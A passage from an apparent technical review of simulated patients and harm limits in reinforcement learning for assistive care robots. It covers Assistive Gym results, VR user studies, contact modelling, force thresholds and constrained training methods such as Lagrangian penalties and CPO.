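| Average | 52.8% | 83.2% | 30.4 |

Average task success in the table rose by 30.4 percentage points from 52.8 percent, a relative increase of about 58 percent. Erickson and colleagues describe this as a 30.4 percent increase. Bathing and dressing account for almost four fifths of the total gain. The seven-point gain in drinking could easily be due to chance, because two sets of 100 trials often differ by that much.

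The best robot also changed between the two conditions in every task except scratching. In dressing, for example, the comparison is between a PR2 assisting a still person and a Sawyer assisting a helpful one. When each robot is compared with itself, average reward was higher with the helpful person in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and task. It was lower in the other four, and the Baxter's scratching reward dropped from 225 to 83, so adding a second learner sometimes made training harder.

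The helpful person is too helpful because of the shared reward. Both policies are trained to maximize

$$J(\pi_R, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\,\bigl(r_R(s_t) + r_H(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy, $\pi_H$ is the person's, $r_R$ is the reward for the task and $r_H$ contains the penalties for rough treatment. In bathing, the simulated person therefore earns exactly as much as the robot for every marker the washcloth removes. Discomfort matters only through the penalties, at weights the designers chose. If an awkward twist of the shoulder exposes more markers and causes no penalty, training will make that twist more likely. A real patient may want to be clean, but may also be tired, in pain, embarrassed or watching television.

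The simulated person also gets far more practice than any patient. At 90 spoonfuls a day, 50,000 feeding episodes would take about 18 months of meals with the same robot. In that time, the two policies can learn behaviour that works only for that pair. If the simulated woman always turns her arm outwards after two seconds, the robot can learn to wait for the turn. The 100 test trials don't reveal this dependence because the robot works with the same partner it trained with. Some researchers try to reduce it by training the robot with many different partners, including adversarial ones.

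Erickson and colleagues argue that people will usually cooperate because they benefit directly from the help. This is reasonable, so a motionless person is too pessimistic a model for many patients. But a robot may still succeed less often with a real patient than with a motionless model, because someone who flinches, coughs or pushes the spoon away is harder to help.

Active people cause another problem in the sixth task, arm manipulation, which Erickson and colleagues left out because the simulated person could often lift the arm back onto the bed without the robot. The strength a designer gives the person therefore partly determines whether the robot has anything to learn.

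### Putting real people into the simulation

In Assistive VR Gym, the virtual reality system in which volunteers rated two sets of policies, a real person controls the simulated person. When the volunteer leans, turns or reaches, the simulated body copies the movement.

The simulated body has 20 controllable joints: seven in each arm, three in the head and three in the waist. The headset's height above the ground sets the body's height, and its position determines how far the simulated waist must bend to put the head in the right place. Two hand controllers track the hands, and the software calculates arm angles that put the simulated hands in the same positions. These angles are only estimates, because several elbow positions can produce the same hand position.

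Erickson, Gu and Kemp first tried the system on members of their own laboratory, using policies trained in the ordinary simulator. Some robots didn't approach the person. During bathing, the PR2 moved away from the volunteer, and during scratching, the Jaco drove its arm behind the wheelchair.

The researchers traced the failures mainly to the simulated person's torso, which had one fixed height for the male body and one for the female body, and to the waist, which never bent. The robots had therefore trained on a narrow set of head and shoulder positions. If someone with a 60-centimetre torso leans forward by 10 degrees, the head moves about 10 centimetres. That was enough to give the network readings unlike those in its training, for which its output can be badly wrong.

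For the revised policies, the simulator picked a random torso height before every episode, between 50 and 70 centimetres for the male body and between 44 and 64 for the female body. It also set each of the three waist joints to a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees. The rest of the training stayed the same, and the person still held one pose for the whole episode.

The eight able-bodied volunteers in the formal study were four women and four men aged 19 to 24. Each completed 16 trials, one for every combination of four tasks, two robots and two versions of the policy. The volunteers knew what each task was, but the researchers didn't tell them how to move or interact with the robot. The order of tasks, robots and policies varied between volunteers.

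| Task and robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, volunteers | Revised policy, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |
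| Average, PR2 | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| Average, Jaco | 46% | 16% | 37% |

In the ordinary simulator, both robots had an average success rate of 46 percent. With volunteers, the original policies succeeded 50 percent of the time on the PR2 and 16 percent on the Jaco, so the simulated score poorly predicted which robot would work. The Jaco's fixed mount on the wheelchair may partly explain the difference.

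The revised policies helped most with scratching, and with drinking on the Jaco. But the Jaco's success in feeding fell from 63 to 45 percent. Neither robot ever wiped off the 30 percent of markers needed for success in bathing, although the average bathing reward improved from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco. Eight yes-or-no trials can only give multiples of 12.5 percent, so figures such as 42 and 45 percent probably come from another way of averaging. With so few trials, small differences in the table mean little.

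The volunteers' ratings improved more clearly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the original policies averaged 1.2 for success in bathing and 3.3 in scratching. Across all tasks, the revised policies scored significantly higher on success, comfort and safety ($p < 0.001$ for each). But an overall rating can be favourable even when the robot always fails at one task, as it did in bathing.

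Erickson, Gu and Kemp also compared the simulated bodies with the volunteers. Torso heights in the original simulator differed significantly from the volunteers' ($p < 0.001$), while those in the revised simulator did not ($p = 0.29$), and head positions showed the same pattern. The researchers take this as evidence that the revised bodies match people better. But a test on eight people can easily miss a difference, and the volunteers' torsos measured 51 to 58 centimetres, while training covered 44 to 70. The revised simulator probably helped because its range included the volunteers, which doesn't require a close match.

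All eight volunteers were young, healthy and willing to cooperate, so the study tested the model of the body but not the models of tremor and weakness. Its method is still useful in practice because a few pilot sessions exposed a fault that 50,000 simulated episodes per policy had not, without physical risk to the participants.

### Training a caregiver and a recipient together

Most of the simulated people described so far sit or lie in place and move an arm or the head. In *Learning to Assist*, Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) trained two full-body simulated humanoids together, one as the caregiver and one as the recipient. The caregiver helps the recipient stand up from the floor or sit up in bed. They have not yet transferred the work to a real robot.

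The two policies learn from recordings of people helping each other. Each body earns reward for staying close to the movements of the corresponding person in the recording, whereas Assistive Gym's shared reward doesn't tie the recipient's behaviour to what a real person did. The researchers used 30 recordings of one person helping another up and 10 recordings of care on a bed. They removed clips that a controller for a single body could reproduce, so that the recipient would need the caregiver.

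The recipient is weak in two ways. A controller in each joint calculates a torque

$$\tau = k_p(\bar{q} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot{q}$ the speed of the joint. The stiffness $k_p$ pulls the joint towards its target and the damping $k_d$ slows it down. Shibata and colleagues halved both values in the affected joints, so the recipient corrects its posture less firmly, and they also capped the torque. In the bed recordings, the cap was 20 newton-metres at the hips, 40 in the torso and 80 at the knees and ankles. For a rough comparison, if the upper body weighs 40 kilograms and its centre of mass is 30 centimetres from the hips, starting to sit up from flat takes about 118 newton-metres. Two hips at 20 each can't supply that, so the recipient has to push off with the arms or get help.

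The reward also treats the two bodies differently:

$$r^{(R)} = \tilde{r}^{(R)}, \qquad r^{(S)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde{r}^{(S)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde{r}^{(R)}$$

Here $\tilde{r}^{(R)}$ and $\tilde{r}^{(S)}$ are the rewards calculated separately for the recipient and the caregiver. Half of the caregiver's final reward depends on the recipient's reward, but the recipient's final reward doesn't depend on the caregiver's. This is closer to real care than a fully shared reward.

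The simpler method of replaying the recorded recipient doesn't work, because a replayed recipient stands up whether or not the caregiver supports it. Shibata and colleagues also tried sequential training, in which they trained the recipient alone, froze its policy, and then trained the caregiver to work with it. On the recordings of people getting up, this succeeded in 62.4 percent of episodes, compared with 74.9 percent for their full method of joint training. When they halved the recipient's stiffness and damping again at test time, success was 50.5 percent with sequential training and 72.8 percent with joint training.

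The full method moves the targets for the caregiver's hands to follow the recipient's actual body instead of the recorded position. This component made the method worse on these recordings, where joint training without it succeeded in 83.4 percent of episodes. The researchers suspect that the recipients moved too much for the targets to stay stable. In the bed recordings, where recipients moved less, the component made little difference under familiar conditions, but it raised success from 49.1 to 67.8 percent when the recipient was 50 percent heavier than in training.

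Another bed experiment shows that testing on the same simulated recipient used in training can mislead. The full method rewards the caregiver for making contact when its hands are close to the recipient. Without this reward, the success rate on the training recipient was higher, at 97.7 percent compared with 85.8 percent for the full method. But when the researchers halved the strength of the recipient's hips, the success rate without the reward fell to 27.7 percent, while the full method's was 73.2 percent. The caregiver trained without the reward had followed the recorded movements closely but had not learned to support a weaker body.

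Both policies start from a controller that can already move a single body. When the researchers trained them from scratch on the bed recordings, only 19.1 percent of episodes counted as successful, and in most of those the recipient exploited the reward by touching the caregiver's waist and using the reaction force to lift its own upper body. Designers of simulated patients need to look for this fault, because it would be counted as successful care if the score depended only on the final posture.

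None of the success rates measures whether the help was gentle. An episode counts as successful if both bodies stay within half a metre of their recorded movements. The contact reward rises with the force at each finger joint up to a threshold, then levels off, so it doesn't penalize a painful grip. In the tests with weaker or heavier bodies, the recipient kept the policy it had learned alongside the caregiver. Those tests therefore cover new physical conditions, but not a person who responds to help differently.

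### Fitting contact to measurements

A simulated person can have realistic joints and still respond wrongly to touch. Designers often model contact as a spring and a damper, then tune the stiffness and damping by hand until the motion looks right. *Beyond Heuristics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead fits these values to recorded motion for a strap that connects a person's pelvis to a walking robot. The robot follows behind the person and intervenes when they lose balance. Feeding and washing are different tasks, but simulating them also requires knowing how hard a soft connection pushes back.

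The model treats the connection as

$$F = Kq + D\dot{q}$$

where $q$ describes how far the strap has shifted and turned relative to the pelvis, $K$ contains six stiffness values and $D$ contains six damping values. Five healthy volunteers wore the strap and moved in set patterns while cameras tracked them. A computer replayed each person's movements in simulation and searched for the 12 values that made the simulated strap move most like the real one.

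The researchers then used average values from the five people to simulate a sixth person walking with the robot. The real strap's sideways position had a standard deviation of 9.8 millimetres, compared with 8.4 in the fitted model, 22.1 in a very soft model and 1.0 in a very stiff one. The fitted model also reproduced the strap's effect on the knee during walking, where the range of motion shrank by 5.4 degrees in both the simulation and the experiment. The model was less accurate at the ankle, where the range grew by 2.7 degrees in the real person but shrank slightly in the simulation.

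Yang and colleagues classify seven of the 12 values as similar enough between people to share, which leaves five to adjust for each new user. The evidence for sharing some of the seven is weak. Vertical stiffness is one of them, yet its 95 percent interval runs from 377 to 39,400 newtons per metre. If the strap stretches by two millimetres, the lower value gives a force of 0.8 newtons and the upper one 79. The search found little consistent difference between people partly because the recorded motion didn't determine the stiffness precisely. A model can therefore reproduce how a strap moves and still be far off on the force it applies. Yang and colleagues leave the comparison of forces, and tests with impaired users, to future work.

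He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, measured force directly. Their simulated person lies on a nursing bed and has a rigid skeleton with soft shells around regions such as the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. The shells dent when a robot presses on them. Springs and dampers between shell and bone pass the force to the skeleton, whose joints can yield, so a push on the forearm also moves the arm.

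To set the softness of the shells, the researchers used a robot arm to press on the forearm and abdomen of a medical training manikin. They recorded the force needed to make dents of different depths, then replayed the same pushes in simulation and adjusted the model until the simulated forces matched the measured ones. This bases the model on physical measurements, but of a manikin rather than human tissue. The model reuses the forearm's values for the upper arm, and the measurements don't cover how the surface recovers when the robot lets go.

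The more responsive body exposed failures that counting completed tasks would have missed. He and colleagues tested a controller in which a language model chooses among scripted movements for touching, pushing and scrubbing the body. It completed 102 of 140 trials (72.9 percent), but only 79 (56.4 percent) without pressing harder than the limit set for the body region. A second system, VoxPoser, which plans movements with language and vision models, completed just 27.9 percent of trials because it often touched the right place too weakly to push or scrub. Its median peak force was 1.5 newtons, compared with 19.5 for the first controller.

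Manikins can also replace the simulator during training. *Physical Twins* (2026) proposes that robots learn to move patients and their limbs by practising on physical phantoms. It argues that complex, high-fidelity models are unsuitable for real-time tasks in homes, and that controllers which simply yield to resistance can't interpret it. An elbow may resist with the same force whether it is stiff or the person is deliberately holding it still to make the robot stop.

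## Turning harm into limits that can be measured

Before a robot can learn to avoid harm, its designers have to decide which measurements count as harmful. They define a *cost*, a number that measures harm or risk at each time step, and keep it separate from the reward for doing the task. They then set a limit on the cost. A robot that stays within the limit can still injure someone if the cost leaves out that type of injury or the limit is too high.

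### Harms and the sensors that register them

| Harm | What a robot can register | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Too much force | Force at the wrist or tool | Contact elsewhere on the robot's arm |
| Pressure on a small area | Force and contact area, if the tool has a touch-sensitive surface | The area, if the only sensor is in the wrist |
| A joint pushed past its range | Joint angles estimated by camera, and rising resistance | This person's own limit, and pain before it |
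| Spills | Food or liquid leaving the spoon or cup | Drips hidden from the camera |
| Choking | Coughing, or how fast food enters the mouth | Food that enters the airway without a cough |
| A snagged garment | A rising pull at the gripper | Where the cloth has caught, and how hard it presses there |
| Fear and discomfort | Words, a stop button, a wince | Distress that the person cannot or does not show |

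Force is the easiest of these to measure, which helps explain why it dominates the research. But harm also depends on how long a force lasts and in which direction it acts. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the brief impact when contact begins from the steady force that follows, and forces that press into a surface from forces that drag along it. A washcloth that presses lightly can still tear thin skin if it drags. A robot that reads its force sensor only when the policy acts, ten times a second, can miss a knock that lasts a fiftieth of a second.

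No sensor measures fear or discomfort directly. Erickson and colleagues cite an earlier wearable device that detects a wince and stops the robot, but people wince after the painful contact has started, and some people's faces cannot show a wince. Designers often use substitutes such as slow movement, which they expect people to find less alarming.

### Seven penalties and their weights

The preference term in Assistive Gym's reward combines several of these harms into a single number at every step:

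$$r_H(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\,\omega_i\,C_i(s)$$

Here $C_i(s)$ is the amount of one unwanted effect in state $s$, and $\omega_i$ is its weight. The switch $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the task uses that term and 0 if it doesn't. All six tasks use the same weights.

| What the term penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand or tool | 0.25 |
| Force away from the place that needs help | 0.01 |
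| Force above 10 newtons near that place | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Force of a garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The only term related to choking is the speed of the food.

The weights also set an exchange rate between harms. Erickson and colleagues leave the full equations to the source code. If the spill term counts particles and the force terms are in newtons, one particle on the person costs 1, and each newton of misplaced force costs 0.01 per step. One particle is then worth

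$$\frac{1}{0.01} = 100\ \text{newton-steps}$$

of misplaced force. At ten steps a second, that is 100 newtons for a tenth of a second, or 10 newtons for a full second. Suppose the robot could steady its spoon by leaning its wrist on the woman's cheek. Leaning with 9 newtons for one second would cost 0.9, so if it saved a single particle, training would favour it.

Like the action term in the feeding reward, the speed penalty doesn't discourage moving fast, because over a whole approach it adds up to the length of the path. Squaring the speed would fix this. For a spoon that covers half a metre, the squared speeds would add up to 0.5 if the approach took 5 seconds and to about 0.17 if it took 15.

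### How task reward pays for harm

Because the simulator adds the penalties to the task reward, a robot can also offset a penalty for harm by doing the task faster. In the feeding example, a 5-second approach accumulated 25 metres less distance penalty than a 15-second one. If the distance term has a weight of 1, those 25 points would offset the penalty for 50 newtons of misplaced force lasting five seconds.

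In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) measured how large such penalties are compared with the rest of the reward. They trained robots in Assistive Gym on the task reward alone, while the simulated person's reward also included penalties for spills, misplaced force and high force. In drinking, spills by the robot trained with PPO reduced the person's reward by an average of 53 points per episode, but the total was still 344 and the robot succeeded in 90 percent of episodes. In bathing, the two force penalties together reduced the person's reward by 5.5 points, to 124.

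Including the penalties in the robot's own reward helps. When Qin and colleagues did this for feeding, the average spill penalty fell from 2.7 to 0.4 and the high-force penalty from 4.6 to 2.1. The size of the drop in the high-force penalty is uncertain, because another of their tables gives the starting value as 18.6 for what appears to be the same robot. They also developed a method that reduced the high-force penalty to 0.3, in which the robot predicts the person's movements and estimates the person's weights from behaviour during training. These are all averages, so a small penalty could mean a slightly heavy touch in every episode or a hard blow in one.

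Qin and colleagues also varied the weights to represent people with different preferences. With the same assumption about units, the exchange rates differ enormously:

| Simulated person | Weight of misplaced force | Weight of high force | Weight of a spilled particle | High force that costs as much as one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive Gym's standard weights | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 newton-steps |
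| Dislikes high force and spills | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 newton-steps |
| Strongly dislikes force | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 newton-steps |
| Has few demands | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 newton-steps |
| Dislikes spills but tolerates force | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 | 2,000 newton-steps |

For the person in the last row, pressing on the lips with 20 newtons for ten seconds is penalized no more than spilling one particle. These weights may describe what someone wants, but they don't measure how much force that person's lips and teeth can withstand. Someone with little feeling in the face might not object to a force that bruises. A robot can reasonably use preferences to balance speed against neatness, but protection from injury shouldn't depend on them.

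In Assistax, Hinckeldey and colleagues give each simulated person preferred ranges of force and speed, and a preference for few separate contacts, which discourages poking. The preferences share a fixed 40 to 50 percent of the maximum reward per step, so giving more weight to force leaves less for speed. The task always counts for at least as much as all the preferences together.

A limit works differently from a penalty. With a penalty, training looks for the policy that maximizes

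$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t - \lambda\,c_t\right)\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is its price in units of reward. With a limit, training instead solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the largest total cost allowed. Under the penalty, one more unit of cost is worthwhile whenever it brings in more than $\lambda$ units of reward. Under the limit, no amount of reward can justify a total above $d$. But the limit is also an allowance. A robot that can feed faster by using all of it has no reason to stay below it, so designers may want a penalty as well.

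A penalty can work well on its own when gentle movement costs the robot little. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot to pick small objects out of a person's open hand, and set 50 newtons as the force at which contact becomes uncomfortable. Reaching the object earns a bonus of 500. A safety term rewards light contact and penalizes contact above the threshold, but its two parts simplify to the same straight line. With the final weights, and leaving out two smaller terms, contact at a force of $F$ newtons earns

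$$500 + 2\,(50 - F)$$

A contact of 5 newtons earns a reward of 590, and one of 100 newtons still earns 400. The reward falls at the same rate above and below the 50-newton threshold, so the threshold doesn't act as a limit.

In simulations by Mulkana and colleagues, the robot exceeded 50 newtons in 52 percent of runs when the reward had no force term and in 13 percent when it had one. Doubling the weight of the force term made the robot overly cautious. They then added terms for smooth movement and smaller steps near the hand, and the rate fell to 0.2 percent, though they also report one violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1 percent. If a care robot touched someone 90 times a day, a rate of 0.2 percent would mean a contact above 50 newtons every five or six days.

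### Limits on averages, steps, probabilities and worst cases

Suppose the cost at each step is the number of newtons by which the force exceeds 10, and let $C$ be the total for one episode. Designers can limit this cost in four ways.

A limit on expected total cost requires the average of $C$ over many episodes to stay at or below $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A decision problem with this kind of limit is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, and several algorithms can train a robot to satisfy the limit. This kind of limit suits harms that build up in small amounts, such as rubbing.

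A limit at every step allows no exceptions:

$$c_t \le c_{\max} \quad \text{for every } t$$

This kind of limit suits forces that can injure immediately. It is also the hardest to guarantee, because force can jump within milliseconds when a spoon touches a tooth, and the robot may not know exactly where the tooth is.

A limit on the probability of violation, or *chance constraint*, allows rare exceptions:

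$$P(C > d) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ might be 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe such limits as less cautious than methods that assume the worst case, but say that they are still too hard to compute for most work in which people and robots cooperate. A chance constraint also treats all violations alike. With $d$ at 25, a total of 26 counts the same as a total of 2,000.

A limit on the worst cases uses the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5 percent. Statisticians call this average the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR:

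$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[C \mid C \text{ is among the worst 5 percent}\right] \le d$$

The choice between these limits can determine whether a dangerous robot passes. In a hypothetical example, robot A feeds someone 100 spoonfuls, one per episode. The cost is 0 in 99 episodes, but in the other the robot presses with 210 newtons for a full second, for a cost of 2,000. Robot B presses with 12.4 newtons for one second in every episode, for a cost of 24 per episode.

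| Limit | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost of at most 25 | Passes (20) | Passes (24) |
| Never more than 10 newtons | Fails in 1 episode | Fails in all 100 |
| At most a 5 percent chance of a total above 25 | Passes (1 percent) | Passes (0 percent) |
| Average of the worst 5 episodes at most 25 | Fails (400) | Passes (24) |

The average hides the severe injury that robot A causes and makes A look safer than robot B. The chance constraint also accepts robot A unless $\delta$ is below 1 percent, even though robot A would seriously hurt someone almost daily at 90 spoonfuls a day. The every-step limit rejects both robots, although robot B only presses slightly too hard. Only the limit on the worst cases rejects A and accepts B.

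No formula can make up for too little testing. If robot A has a 1 percent chance of causing an injury with each spoonful, it has a 37 percent chance of causing none in 100 trials, and its measured cost would then be zero under all four limits. Mulkana and colleagues ran 360 real handovers with 12 participants, using a run-time filter, and the force always stayed below 10 newtons. Even if the handovers were independent, this result would be consistent with up to about 0.8 percent of handovers reaching 10 newtons in the long run.

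Designers also have to decide what each limit covers. An allowance of 25 per spoonful becomes 2,250 over a day of 90 spoonfuls, which may be too much for one sore spot on the lip. Separate limits for spills and force prevent a robot from pressing harder in return for spilling less, which a single combined limit would again allow.

### Where the thresholds come from

All of these limits depend on a threshold, and much of the research uses round numbers. Assistive Gym starts to penalize force near the target at 10 newtons. In their virtual reality study, Erickson and colleagues cite an earlier source for this figure in the scratching task, but Assistive Gym applies it as a general preference. Qin and colleagues used the same figure for feeding, drinking and bathing. Assistax sets targets of 3 newtons for scratching and 1 newton at the mouth, while ContactRL's threshold for a hand is 50 newtons.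 These figures don't form an agreed scale, partly because some are targets for good contact and others mark where discomfort begins.

A force threshold also doesn't account for the area of contact. Ten newtons applied with the edge of a spoon produce far higher pressure than ten newtons applied with a broad washcloth, but both count the same toward the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues point to safety limits in two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers people who work beside such robots. It gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body, based on the levels at which healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates this material. These limits have a better basis than a round number in a simulator, but they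 are meant for workplaces, where most people can pull a hand away or shout.

ISO 13482 is more relevant because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including those that physically assist people. It excludes robots that count as medical devices, which may rule out some machines for patients. It also leaves fuller numerical data for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women to later editions. None of the three documents gives separate force limits for frail skin or for people who cannot report pain.

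This gap matters because a limit based on pain works only if pain comes before injury and the person can report it. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing while a strap cuts into the skin, and someone with advanced dementia may feel pain but be unable to say where it comes from. Thin, dry skin can tear at forces that a healthy volunteer would barely notice, especially if a cloth drags across it. Designers could set limits well below the workplace ones, but they have little evidence for how far below. If the limits are too low, the robot may press too lightly to wash an arm or be unable to pull a sleeve past the elbow.

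## Training the robot to keep within the limits

PPO raises reward but has no built-in way to keep a cost below a limit. Researchers have added one by changing what the algorithm maximizes, the direction of each update, or the actions the robot may try while it learns. Most of these methods are designed to produce a policy that meets the limit once training ends, but they differ greatly in how much harm they allow before then.

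### The constrained decision problem

The standard description of a task in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward and the discount factor. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each with its own limit $d_i$. The policies that respect every limit form the feasible set

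$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k\}, \qquad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_{i,t}\right]$$

and the solution is the policy in this set with the highest expected reward. In feeding, $c_1$ could be the force above 10 newtons and $c_2$ the number of spilled particles.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard form for safe training. In this approach, the robot maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. They argue that designers can't work out in advance how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour in the reward to get the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns dangerous behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A cost can also be reused across tasks. A cost for hitting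 the person applies to both feeding and washing, whereas a reward for delivering food is no use in washing.

Critics object that constraints still depend on a cost function, which someone has to write and may get wrong. Ray and colleagues answer that programs can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. Learned costs help only if the judgements cover the harm in question. For example, a cost that leaves out contact area would still let a robot lift a person's arm with the edge of a scoop.

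### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty and change its size during training. With a single cost, the problem is to maximize $J_r(\pi)$, the expected total reward, while keeping $J_c(\pi) \le d$. The method combines the two in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Now fix a policy and look for the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger $\lambda$ always makes $L$ smaller, without end. If the policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value of $L$ occurs at $\lambda = 0$ and equals $J_r(\pi)$. The problem

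$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi, \lambda)$$

therefore has the same solution as the original one, because any policy that breaks the limit scores minus infinity.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy only has to maximize the total of $r_t - \lambda c_t$. PPO can do this once designers substitute that quantity for the reward. With the policy fixed, the slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, and a small step downhill gives the multiplier update:

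$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, and $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty weight rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the cost in feeding is the force above 10 newtons, summed over the steps of an episode, with a limit of 25. The robot can approach in 5 seconds or in 15. The fast approach earns 25 more points of reward, as in the earlier example, but its average cost is 45 because the spoon often hits the lips hard. The slow approach has a cost of 5. If each unit of cost is penalised by $\lambda$, the fast approach is penalised by $40\lambda$ more than the slow one, so it stops being worthwhile once $\lambda$ passes 0.625. In this example, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.02.

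| Update | Average cost in the batch | Calculation | New $\lambda$ | Extra penalty for the fast approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (all fast) | 0 + 0.02 × (45 − 25) | 0.40 | 16 |
| 2 | 45 (all fast) | 0.40 + 0.02 × (45 − 25) | 0.80 | 32 |
| 3 | 41 (nine in ten fast) | 0.80 + 0.02 × (41 − 25) | 1.12 | 44.8 |

After the second update, the slow approach is the better choice, but PPO changes the policy in small steps, so most episodes in the third batch are still fast. The average cost stays above 25 for several more batches, and the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is far above 0.625, so training keeps moving the policy towards the slow approach until the cost is about 5. The multiplier then falls by 0.4 per update. Once it drops below 0.625, the fast approach is the better choice again, and the cycle repeats. The multiplier oscillates because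 it adds up past violations and the policy responds to it late.

In simulation, these swings waste computing time. On a real person, each upward swing would mean another series of hard contacts. An update in Assistive Gym uses 36 episodes, so the three updates in the table cover 108 spoonfuls, nearly all of them fast. Ray and colleagues measure safety by the average cost per step over the whole of training, and they acknowledge that a run with large swings can score the same as a steady one. Training may also end in an unsafe part of the cycle, which would leave the finished robot with an unsafe policy. To avoid this, designers can save several versions of the policy, test each one and keep one that meets the limit.

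*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes two variants that damp the oscillation. One adds terms to the multiplier update, borrowed from the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. The other adds a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from the limit.

Even with a perfectly steady multiplier, the robot would use up its whole allowance. If it had only these two approaches, the best feasible policy would use the fast one for half of all spoonfuls, which would make the average cost exactly 25.

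Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *GUARD*, a collection of test tasks and algorithms, that basic Lagrangian methods do not guarantee that the trained policy will respect the limit. Some versions provably settle on a feasible policy, but only under strong assumptions, such as that training has no unsafe solution to get stuck in. Designers would choose a Lagrangian method for training in simulation when an average describes the harm well, as it does for rubbing. The method needs only a small change to PPO.

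### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to keep every new version of the policy within the limit. It extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO. TRPO measures how far an update shifts the probabilities of actions, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and allows only updates inside a small "trust region" around the current policy. CPO searches the same region for the update with the most reward, but it also requires that

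$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s, a)\right] \le d$$

The first term is the cost of the current policy $\pi_k$. The cost advantage $A_c$ measures how much more harm an action leads to than the current policy's usual behaviour, and the expectation is over the actions the new policy would take. The left side therefore estimates the new policy's cost. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the condition, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost most.

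CPO has a mathematical bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. The bound assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly and uses the true advantages, but in practice it approximates the update and estimates the advantages from a batch. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the forecast multiplies the expected cost advantage by 100, so an average error of 0.1 in that advantage changes the forecast by 10, which is large beside a limit of 25. CPO makes sense when violations during training matter, the starting policy is already safe and the robot collects enough data to estimate cost well.

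### Safety critics and a backup policy

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow from an action. The robot can consult it before acting and hand over to a cautious backup policy when the estimate is too high. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed a method of this kind called SAILR. Its critic estimates $\bar{Q}(s,a)$, roughly the probability of eventually entering an unsafe state if the robot takes action $a$ now and the backup policy $\mu$ controls it from then on. The backup takes over immediately if

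$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\eta$ is now a tolerance.

Suppose the backup policy is to withdraw the spoon slowly. From the current position, withdrawing carries a 1 percent risk of injury, and the robot's proposed push carries a 6 percent risk. The difference of 5 percentage points exceeds the tolerance of 3, so the backup takes over. Now suppose the woman has bitten down on the spoon, and both actions carry a 40 percent risk. The robot keeps control because withdrawing would be no safer. A rule based only on the push's risk would intervene here without reducing the danger.

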